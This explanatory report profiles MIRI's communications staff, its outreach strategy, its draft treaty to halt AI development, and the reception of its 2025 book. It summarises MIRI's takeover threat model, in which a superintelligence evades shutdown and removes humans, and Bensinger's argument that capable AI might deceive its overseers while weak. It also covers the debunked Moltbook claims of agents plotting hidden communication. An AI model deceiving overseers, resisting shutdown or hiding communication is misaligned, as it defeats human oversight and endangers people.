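# MIRI's communications staff and its public outreach since 2023

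## Why did MIRI turn to public outreach, and who does the work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable AI systems. Its staff expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task, and they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. For most of its history, MIRI researched alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. It turned to public outreach in 2023, and its communications team grew from two people at the start of 2024 to thirteen by March 2026. Rob Bensinger had done most of the communications work alone for a decade. Gretta Duleba then built the team, and Harlan Stewart is now its Head of Outreach.

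Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. MIRI's staff often call it "x-risk", though that term strictly also covers other permanent catastrophes. They want an international halt, an agreement among governments to stop development towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. "Off switch" is their name for the laws, chip controls and procedures that would let governments carry out a halt if they chose to.

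### From research to campaigning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is nearly the opposite of the organisation's present purpose. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such a system with human values was a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, over a decade before anyone coined the term "alignment". Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and morality to help build a research field. LessWrong, the online forum where MIRI's staff still publish, grew out of these posts. The institute took its current name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics,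 holding workshops to attract researchers from other disciplines.

In 2017, the money going into AI and the pace of results persuaded MIRI's leaders that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, so they added a new, engineering-heavy line of research to their mathematical work. By 2020, progress on alignment was still slow, at MIRI and everywhere else, and the leaders no longer expected their existing research to succeed in time. They think alignment research is too slow relative to AI development, but they accept that researchers may one day solve alignment, and the halt MIRI asks for would last until they do.

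MIRI's leaders turned to public outreach not only because they were pessimistic about research but also because the response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave them reason to think that people would listen. In a strategy update of January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that such developments seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as extreme. He wrote that policymakers were now talking about extinction, and more sensibly than before. He called this "a glimmer of hope" but thought that public opinion would have to move much further before governments did enough.

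MIRI had also long kept quiet about how powerful AI could become, because many of its staff believed that discussing it publicly would only excite people and speed up development. A staff member, almost certainly Duleba, described that view in the online discussion under MIRI's leadership announcement of October 2023, and added that many colleagues now thought the balance of risks and benefits had changed. The staff member wrote that seven months of media appearances and polling had shown the public to be much more receptive than MIRI expected. Staff were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and had wrongly assumed that the public would react the same way. Anyone could now try GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so the subject no longer sounded like science fiction. The staff member wrote of friends and family who had not yet heard about the danger, "I think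 it's time to freak them out." The comment gives no polling figures, so it is better evidence of what MIRI believed in 2023 than of public opinion.

Yudkowsky had opened the new outreach early that year with an article in TIME, in which he argued that a pause in AI development would fall short and that "We Need to Shut it All Down". He then gave a TED talk. Stewart later wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky also wrote in the article that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". When a LessWrong reader suggested that this phrasing had made the argument easier to mock, the same staff member, who had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI, agreed that the wording was a mistake but did not retract the policy. The staff member explained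 that MIRI had not foreseen how people would take the line and would have worded it more clearly if it had.

The January 2024 update set three objectives:

- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until humanity understands it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless actors.
- Communications: share MIRI's picture of the situation with a broad audience, especially where speaking openly would help make a subject normal to discuss.
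- Research: keep funding a portfolio of projects, alignment among them, though with less hope than before.

Bourgon expected the first two to take priority over the third. In 2024 MIRI also started a Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could agree on a halt, monitor it and enforce it.

US tax law also pushed MIRI towards communications. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it can spend only a limited part of its budget on policy work, and staff time counts towards the limit. In the 2023 discussion on LessWrong, the staff member who had helped edit the TIME article thought MIRI was unlikely to set up a whole policy division, and said that it instead gave technical advice to allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. A colleague was interested in exploring direct work with policymakers, though this was well outside MIRI's expertise. Bourgon did meet legislators in December 2023,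 when he was one of sixteen guests at a bipartisan Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

Some readers of the update doubted the plan. One asked how confident MIRI could be that a foundational research institute would make any difference in policy. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while talking people out of technical research, leaving the world with neither a halt nor a solution. This second objection is stronger the more likely one thinks alignment research is to finish in time. MIRI thinks that is very unlikely, so on its view discouraging some of the research would do little harm.

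MIRI's leadership changed along with its strategy. Bourgon, who had been chief operating officer and was the longest-serving member of staff after Yudkowsky, took over the senior role from Nate Soares on trial in February 2023 and formally in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. The change partly reflected how MIRI already ran, since Soares had long concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon handled daily business. Soares also said that, after years of low morale and few hopeful paths, wider awareness of AI had opened political possibilities that he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

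### Building the team

Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013. MIRI describes his job as explaining its research and strategy to outsiders. Howe recalls in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that Bensinger largely did the communications work himself from 2014. Duleba became full-time communications manager in September 2023. She had been a senior software engineering manager at Google, running large teams on Google Maps and Google Analytics, and then a relationship counsellor. At the start of 2024 the two of them were the whole team, and Duleba's task was to expand it.

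Stewart joined in February 2024 as a communications generalist. He had taught mathematics and programming, then worked at AI Impacts, a research group. There, according to MIRI's *Harlan Stewart* page, he helped write a survey asking thousands of researchers what they expected of AI. Two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, followed in late April. Howe's previous job was teaching high school English, according to MIRI's *Mitchell Howe* page. Late that year, Duleba stepped back from management to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, already on MIRI's staff, joined the team to take over some of her duties.

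That left five people, which fits MIRI's (2026) statement in its March newsletter that the communications team had grown "from 5 people to 13". Most of the growth must have come from the hiring round that MIRI opened in December 2025. MIRI's undated *Team* page lists only ten people with communications or writing titles. MIRI has not explained the difference, but the larger number may include people like Sabien, whom the page leaves out.

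It is unclear who runs the communications team, since no one on the staff list is titled head of communications. Stewart is Head of Outreach, Donald Gauvreau is Core Communications Manager, and Howe, as Lead Media Analyst, tracks what the public understands about AI and how well MIRI's messages work. Bensinger's title is "Communications". In the winter hiring round, MIRI directed applicants' questions to Sabien's address, which suggests that Sabien helped with recruitment. Sabien was still writing with the leadership in September 2026, when Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published an anniversary post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

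Duleba still works with MIRI in a smaller role. According to MIRI's *Gretta Duleba* page, she used to be its full-time communications manager and is now Yudkowsky's executive assistant, helping with special projects as needed.

### What Bensinger, Duleba and Stewart have said

Bensinger's best-known pieces are for people who already follow the debate. In 2023 he set out ten relatively basic reasons to expect ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in all areas. That December he posted "AI Views Snapshots", a blank chart that anyone could fill in with their views and probabilities. He thought that arguments on social media had become tribal, with people labeled doomers or accelerationists, and that they would go better if people made concrete claims and gave numbers.

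In June 2024, Bensinger replied to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by about 2030 and urged the United States to build it before China. Bensinger argued that the US government should not race to develop it at all, as Stewart noted in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*. The two men agreed, among other things, that the technology was close and that governments should treat it as a matter of national security. But Aschenbrenner thought alignment was hard but solvable along the way, so it mattered greatly who built superintelligence first. MIRI believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, in which case the country that wins the race dies with the others. Howe counted the reply among MIRI's highlights of the year on X.

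When someone asked Duleba why she treated communications as separate from research, she replied that what MIRI needed to explain was "nowhere near the research frontier". Reporters commonly asked why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI, and answering that takes no research background. Her team had a list of the couple of dozen most common questions, and most were at about that level. She conceded that MIRI had also been bad at explaining its own research, partly because it had deliberately kept some of that work secret, but fixing this was not her first priority.

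MIRI hired Stewart and Howe, who had both been teachers and did not come from alignment research. But even easy questions were hard to answer in a form that everyone at MIRI would accept. The senior staff knew how clever people close to the field misread the argument, while the new writers knew how ordinary audiences struggle with technical material, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Howe reports that by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything. Duleba collected her colleagues' ideas about how the argument fits together and how people respond to it, then tested them in long conversations with people who had varying knowledge of the subject. Howe says this had "some success" but gives no results. MIRI missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, and Howe ranks the text as the biggest difficulty with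 the site.

In May 2024 Duleba published the team's strategy. It distinguishes durable "rock" content, such as books, websites and explainers, from short-lived "wave" content that responds to the news, such as interviews and social media posts.

Stewart did a large share of the wave work. He and Duleba ran the press office in 2024, where they arranged interviews, gave journalists background information and put documentary makers in touch with MIRI's spokespeople. In April 2024 he revived the MIRI newsletter, which had not appeared since July 2022. He also wrote a digest of AI news for colleagues about twice a week, and later shared it with other organisations that work to prevent AI catastrophe. Of the new staff, he put the most effort into X and, by Howe's account, got the most response there. He was still signing the newsletter in December 2025 (Stewart, 2025). Bensinger and Alana Horowitz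 Friedman, one of the new hires, signed the issues of March and June 2026. The June issue is MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

Stewart drew wide press attention in early 2026 for questioning viral screenshots from Moltbook, a newly opened social network on which AI agents post and comment. The screenshots seemed to show agents plotting to talk where humans could not read them, and the New York Post ran a headline about bots "plotting humanity's downfall". Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots and wrote on X, "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake" (quoted by 9to5Mac). He traced two of them to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging products. The third showed a post proposing private communication. Reason (2026), which used his findings to argue against the panic, reported that this post may never have existed. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the site's content was probably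 a mixture, some of it written by humans.

A story about machines conspiring in secret would have suited MIRI's message, but Stewart spoke against it while it was still spreading. This suggests that the team doesn't pass on every alarming story about AI, though a single case is weak evidence about a whole team. His caution about the site was also justified, because the Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and could not reliably tell which ones people had written.

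## What do they say, to whom, and why so bluntly?

MIRI's staff tell governments and the public that superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless countries agree to stop developing it. They refuse to soften this because they think a milder message would not persuade governments to do enough. Duleba explained this reasoning in the communications strategy MIRI published in May 2024, and Howe reported in early 2025 that the team still broadly followed it.

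### The May 2024 strategy

Duleba aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians usually build coalitions by compromising, and she feared that compromise would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only once they understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, "including their children".

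Persuading them could take longer than MIRI thinks the world has, so MIRI also asks for something smaller, an off switch. According to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, governments would first identify the developers, track the chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would then agree on plans and a chain of command for a shutdown.

MIRI hopes that the off switch will win wider support than a ban, because it would also help in lesser emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic. There are some signs of this. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly endorses the off switch but partly disagrees with a long halt. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and MIRI shared the statement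 in its newsletter. But it is much easier to support having an off switch than to support using it, and MIRI accepts that the switch will protect people only if governments use it in time.

Duleba added in a footnote that MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely, and that never building them "would be tragic".

Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with national security experience who think carefully about risk. She did not expect to convince most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think she had to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. Most of the team's material would be basic, but she also wanted to keep talking to technical readers, who are MIRI's most committed advocates. She thought only they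 could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard, and called these discussions "putting ourselves on trial".

In the strategy's cycle of wave and rock content, a newcomer might first see a MIRI spokesperson on a talk show, which is wave content. She then looks MIRI up and finds its website or a book, which is rock content that explains the argument at length. Now better informed and more worried, she subscribes to the newsletter or follows a staff member on social media. This is wave content again, and it reminds her of the subject as news breaks.

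Duleba used the cycle to look for where MIRI was losing people. She found work to do almost everywhere and decided to start with the rock content: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for points too intricate for the book. For wave content, the team had tried opinion articles, podcasts and interviews. Duleba found it hard to measure which of these worked, so she kept using all of them.

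She also listed what the team would not do:

- Protests and grassroots campaigning: these did not suit MIRI's strengths, and other groups were making progress. Some staff protest as individuals.
- Demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities: Duleba thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most dangerous ones, it would be too late.
- Raising Yudkowsky's profile: his time and energy already limited what MIRI could do, and Duleba wanted a second public face. Howe later called spokesperson "an especially tough role to fill", and Yudkowsky was a co-author of the book that followed.

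### Why they expect extinction

Bensinger wrote most of *The Problem* (2024), the longer of the two explainers on MIRI's website, with major contributions from Howe. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stop at human ability, because computers run faster than brains and engineers can enlarge and redesign AI systems. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult tasks, and the explainer argues that a system that can do this must keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles. It says nobody knows how to choose that outcome reliably. Developers train a system until it behaves well, but they cannot check what goals the training has produced. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up liking junk food. According to *The Problem*, a superintelligence with almost any goal would do better with more resources, no rivals and nobody able to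 switch it off. Humans use those resources and could build a rival, so it would have reason to remove them, or would make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its projects. Developers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

MIRI's research leaders think the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. Most AI researchers who answer surveys give much lower figures. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

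Matthew Barnett, who put the chance below 20%, criticised the argument in the discussion under MIRI's strategy. He praised the strategy's candour but thought MIRI relied on analogies and made no new predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. He therefore considered it premature to shut down a whole field on this basis. Other readers answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. They gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which will predictably beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett replied that this comparison assumes what MIRI needs to prove, that humanity will face a single AI in a contest the AI wants to win. How plausible MIRI's 90% seems depends largely on whether one accepts that assumption.

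### What a halt would require

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an off switch followed by a halt. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft treaty to show what a halt could look like. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

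The treaty would limit how much computation developers use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers could train freely.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. By 2025, developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed maximum. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

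To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the few factories that make them.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, which they call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A limit on computation alone would soon fail, because developers could do that work without any inspector watching. They think governments could police the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments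 would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Yudkowsky had written about airstrikes on rogue data centres in a single clause of his TIME article, but the draft sets conditions. Members must first exhaust other means, except in emergencies. They must also limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and end their action once the work stops.

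The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when, among other conditions, researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for several years and experts agree that their methods work. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and ending the American lead, that it would risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. But they think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

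Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for this treaty, so they propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

MIRI's general statements are sometimes broader than its proposal. MIRI says on its website that the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment. But the draft treaty would allow small models, narrow applications and some monitored training of medium-sized models. A reader who saw only the website would think MIRI wants a broader ban than it does.

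### Why they refuse to soften the message

Several people told Duleba to be more diplomatic. They said she should stay well inside the Overton window, be pragmatic, and preserve MIRI's credibility rather than risk it by sounding strange. She thought they meant well but mistook MIRI for a newcomer that did not understand politics.

The advice has a good record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits people working inside governments with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and safety testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. By contrast, no government has agreed to a halt. However, the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Transformer also quotes the researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that a popular movement would attract simplistic proposals and associate reasonable organisations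 with "perceived crackpot protesters". His objection applies only partly to MIRI, which seeks public support but does not organise protests.

In the comments on Howe's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd objected more directly to MIRI's wording. He supported plain speaking but thought MIRI overstated what anyone knows. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so he thought it more accurate and more persuasive to call for strong evidence of safety before anyone builds such systems. He argued that a 50% chance of everyone dying is alarming enough, and that claiming near-certainty lets opponents mock "doomers" as foolish or dishonest.

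A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI gives its own view and has never claimed to speak for all experts. The employee added that "if we build it we all die" can be true even if alignment is not very hard. Companies would only have to build superintelligence before anyone solved alignment, which the employee thought likely given how little they spend on it. Another commenter doubted that everyone would die even then, because a superintelligence with alien goals might keep some humans alive if doing so took almost none of its resources. Herd answered that MIRI could keep its own estimate and mention the range of expert opinion beside it.

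Duleba had given three reasons for being blunt. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so nobody was speaking candidly in the public debate. Audiences were also tired of political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she thought that only the full message would persuade governments to take measures as drastic as a halt. She accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it, but expected it to keep a reputation for honesty.

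Her point about the candid end of the debate was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think "it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. But few organisations ask for as much as MIRI does. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a plan in July for an international deal under which companies would continue towards superintelligence, but slowly, over perhaps a decade.

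Duleba's claim that drastic measures need the full message is plausible, since a government that thinks the danger is small has no reason to close its largest AI projects. But it justifies being blunt about the danger and the remedy more than it justifies claiming near-certainty. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and argue for the same halt on that basis. If they are right, MIRI does not need to convince its audience that the chance is 90%. Its staff could not honestly give 10% as their own estimate, but they could follow Herd's suggestion and be just as candid.

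### Saying only what they mean

Howe wrote *Communications in Hard Mode* about six months after joining, partly to explain why the team had published so little. He wrote that the writers try not to use arguments they know to be weak, repeat claims merely because they have heard them, or hide their real aims. They also try to label guesses as guesses and avoid language that would please one political side. Another rule is not to ask for more than they want. If they ask for a halt that may last decades, they are not hoping to settle for modest regulation. The off switch is compatible with this rule because MIRI says openly that it also wants a halt.

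These rules make popular writing difficult. Howe wanted his work to be engaging, but the team feared that lively prose would make readers assume MIRI was selling something and look for hidden motives.

At a retreat in August 2024, staff settled some of the disagreements about audiences that had delayed their publishing. They later adjusted their priorities after talking to policy insiders in Washington. Alongside Duleba's interviews, Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly. Howe reported that this work produced new hypotheses that still needed testing. MIRI had therefore committed to blunt wording before it had good evidence of how different audiences would respond.

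The same disagreements also held up the new website, as did trouble with web developers and changes of strategy partway through. It opened in early 2025 with *The Problem* and the shorter briefing. Howe wrote that the team planned to err toward publishing on time that year, even when staff were not fully satisfied with the wording.

Publishing quickly had already led to mistakes. In MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Stewart cited a Politico article and wrote that some leading AI companies appeared to be breaking voluntary agreements they had made at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The next day he added a note at the top saying that, after reading more discussion, he was "highly uncertain" whether the companies had made specific commitments at all. He added the note even though the original claim had suited MIRI's case, and he left that claim in place so readers could see what he had got wrong.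 In July he corrected a smaller error, an old interview with Yudkowsky that he had listed as new.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and Howe appear to have exaggerated how quickly AI surpasses people. They wrote that once AI can do something at all, it "vastly outstrips" humans at it immediately or very soon afterwards. When MIRI posted the essay on LessWrong in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that this was false for chess, Go, essay writing and programming. Another commenter, who defended the essay's main point, estimated that chess programs had taken about forty years to go from human level to far beyond it.

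Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thought the error mattered because it hid a central disagreement. If AI stays near human level for a few years before becoming superintelligent, people will have time to study it, use it for alignment research and see the danger for themselves. In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, the essay's editor replied that it was not clear these years would make people safer, and that newcomers were not asking about them. Shlegeris answered that many thoughtful readers reject MIRI's conclusion because they think those years could be enough. He had the better argument by the team's own rules, since readers can't judge whether that stage matters if the writer leaves it out. The commenter who had defended the main point agreed that the passage was exaggerated and became more convinced that it needed rewriting.

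## How was the 2025 book promoted, and how was it received?

MIRI's communications staff spent 2025 promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the short book for general readers that Duleba had planned the year before. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it and gave the interviews. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list but cost far more than it earned. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it, and some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also fear that AI could take over.

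### The campaign

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication, in the LessWrong post *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025). He asked readers to preorder it, because preorders count towards first-week sales, which affect a book's place on the bestseller list. Preorders also affect how many copies the publisher prints, and shops with more copies in stock promote a book harder. Soares understood that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". He added that bulk orders would not help, because the list's compilers discount them.

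One reader asked why MIRI would hold back an urgent warning for four months. A MIRI employee answered that this was about as fast as the publishing industry moves, and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people. Another reader asked whether informed sceptics had seen drafts. Soares replied that the focus groups had mostly been people who knew nothing about the subject, since they were the intended audience. He wrote that MIRI had spent plenty of time arguing with informed sceptics, but that this material would go into an online supplement. Because of this decision, several expert reviewers later complained that the book skipped their objections.

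The supplement served the same purpose as the detailed online reference in Duleba's 2024 plan. It answers objections at length. The book's website also included an annotated draft treaty.

In its July 2025 newsletter, MIRI tried to attract more buyers by offering people who preordered the book an online conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and a later session with both authors. It also invited designers to compete to make advertisements for the book, so it evidently meant to advertise, though its later accounts give no figure for advertising spending.

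Soares had asked readers with famous friends to make introductions, and MIRI sought endorsements from well outside the AI field. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) listed endorsements from a retired three-star general, several former directors at the White House National Security Council, the geneticist George Church and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also endorsed the book. The security officials' endorsements suited Duleba's plan to reach people who advise governments on risk, and the mix of political views among endorsers made the book harder to dismiss as partisan.

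Not all the endorsers accepted the claim in the book's title. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called the book "an eloquent and urgent plea" to step back from self-annihilation. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said only that it outlined a "thought-provoking scenario" and raised critical risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended it for understanding why many people think superintelligence is uniquely risky. An endorsement like Bengio's is evidence that a serious person thinks the subject deserves attention, but it doesn't show that he agrees everyone will die.

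The book came out in the United States on 16 September and in Britain two days later. In MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), staff asked supporters to buy it that week, review it online and talk about it without worrying about a polished PR strategy. They published discussion questions for reading groups and offered some groups help with copies and facilitators. MIRI had hired a publicist, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, helped build the website.

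The Atlantic printed an edited excerpt, and the New York Times profiled Yudkowsky and interviewed him on its podcast *Hard Fork*. Soares went on Bannon's *War Room*. In the following weeks, the authors' interviews included *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's podcast. Soares did much of this work, which gave MIRI the second public face Duleba had wanted. MIRI says the interviews drew millions of views, so the argument has probably reached many more people through them than through the book.

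According to MIRI's hiring notice that winter, the communications team had organised itself around the "singular goal" of a successful launch and let some other work slide. The team had only about seven full-time members, including the two authors. The employee who wrote the release-day post said the project had consumed "approximately all of my life force" for six months. MIRI credits the team as a whole, so it is hard to tell what each person did before publication. Afterwards, Bensinger and Sabien were among those who publicly answered the critics.

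### Sales, prizes and costs

The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible all put the book on their lists of the year's best, and its British publisher says the New Statesman did too. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book had early rankings of eighth for nonfiction on Apple Books and second in the UK. MIRI says the book was available in seven other languages by June 2026, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean, with German and Mandarin editions expected later that year. The Mandarin edition may matter most, since MIRI's draft treaty depends on China.

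MIRI and the publishers cite the book's rankings, but no reliable count of copies sold is public. A place on the list means that the book outsold most of its competitors in one week. If Soares's estimate was right, about 10,000 orders could have been enough to make the list, so the ranking alone does not show that the book reached a mass readership.

MIRI wrote in the fundraising appeal that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income". Soares and Yudkowsky had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime" from it. MIRI accepted the loss because it wanted the book to raise an alarm, and it treated the spending much like another charity's campaign costs. It has not said how large the loss was. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, within its usual range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million. This suggests that it paid for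 the campaign mainly by doing less other work.

### What reviewers thought

MIRI described journalists' reactions to the book as polarised. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it "the scariest book of the year" and said the only question worth asking about it was whether its central claim is correct. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but found it "such a chore to read". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, reviewed it very favourably.

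The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed the book as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment", but its reviewer thought Yudkowsky harder to ignore than most people who predict disaster, because he was among the first to take superintelligence seriously. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) objected that the book's argument depends on unresolved questions.

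### Collier's criticism and Sabien's reply

Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she argued that AI technology had changed completely and that the book's authors had failed to change their conclusion in response. When Yudkowsky worked out his main arguments in the 2000s, he pictured AI as something programmers would write by hand. Developers now use deep learning, training large neural networks on data, and the system's behaviour emerges from that training.

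To make the point, Collier cited the book's argument that because modern AI is "grown, not crafted", its makers cannot choose its values. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected people to craft AI, yet he still concluded that its values would turn out alien, because they would shift as the system rapidly improved itself. Collier recognized that the authors might answer that superintelligence is dangerous however it is made, but she asked why they would then spend a chapter on the method.

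Sabien answered in December 2025, in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, describing the answer as one employee's understanding of Yudkowsky's view. Sabien wrote that the choice between older methods and deep learning was "never a crux", because any system able to end wars or cure ageing would have to be extremely capable, and there are far more ways to build such a system that doesn't care about people than one that does. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even if engineers understood every part of the machine, and it is harder with deep learning because they don't.

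This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Someone who expects a bridge to fall even though its builders understand the steel has no reason to relax on learning that they don't. The history is also less damaging to Yudkowsky than it first looked. Sabien was answering a commenter who had claimed that Yudkowsky still favoured hand-written AI in about 2015, but who later withdrew the recollection as unreliable. Another reader quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said the usual hand-written systems would never produce general intelligence. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of neural networks for years, but he has admitted that this was a mistake, as Collier acknowledges.

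Sabien's reply does not address the rest of Collier's criticism. Developers train these deep learning systems on human writing, which is full of human values, and Collier notes that they have made openly hostile chatbots very rare. If opaque training is a reason to worry more, these facts might be a reason to worry less, and MIRI has to show why they are not.

MIRI does try to show this. Sabien pointed to three chapters of the supplement, and Bensinger has argued that developers' fixes are shallow patches that hold in familiar situations but can fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how deep learning behaves, and experiments could support or weaken it. The book's central sentence is also about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Alignment may be hard whatever the method, but the title asserts that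 failure is nearly certain, which depends a great deal on the method.

### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

Will MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. His short review on X drew over a hundred thousand views. He thought the book skipped the crucial period when AI is near human level, the same criticism Shlegeris made of *The Problem*. He expected people in that period to use each AI system to help align the next, slightly better one. He also thought the proposed halt was "extremely unlikely to happen" and could backfire, since weaker developers would catch up while the leaders paused.

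In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger compared gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general can eventually stage a coup, and his behaviour while he was too weak to succeed is a poor guide to what he will do once he is strong enough. Bensinger did not expect AI assistants to solve the problem either. Drawing on a conversation with a colleague, he argued that assistants too simple to have dangerous aims would be as stumped as humans, while more capable ones might have reason to mislead them.

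Collier had made a related complaint, that the book's argument depends on AI improving in a sudden leap and that the book barely defends this idea. Bensinger answered that the disaster in the book involves no such leap. Readers discussing *More Was Possible* on LessWrong made the same point, noting that the fictional AI, Sable, considers making itself much smarter but decides against it because it does not yet know how to align the result with its own goals. The book's confidence in its conclusion may still depend on a leap, because slower progress would give researchers more time to learn.

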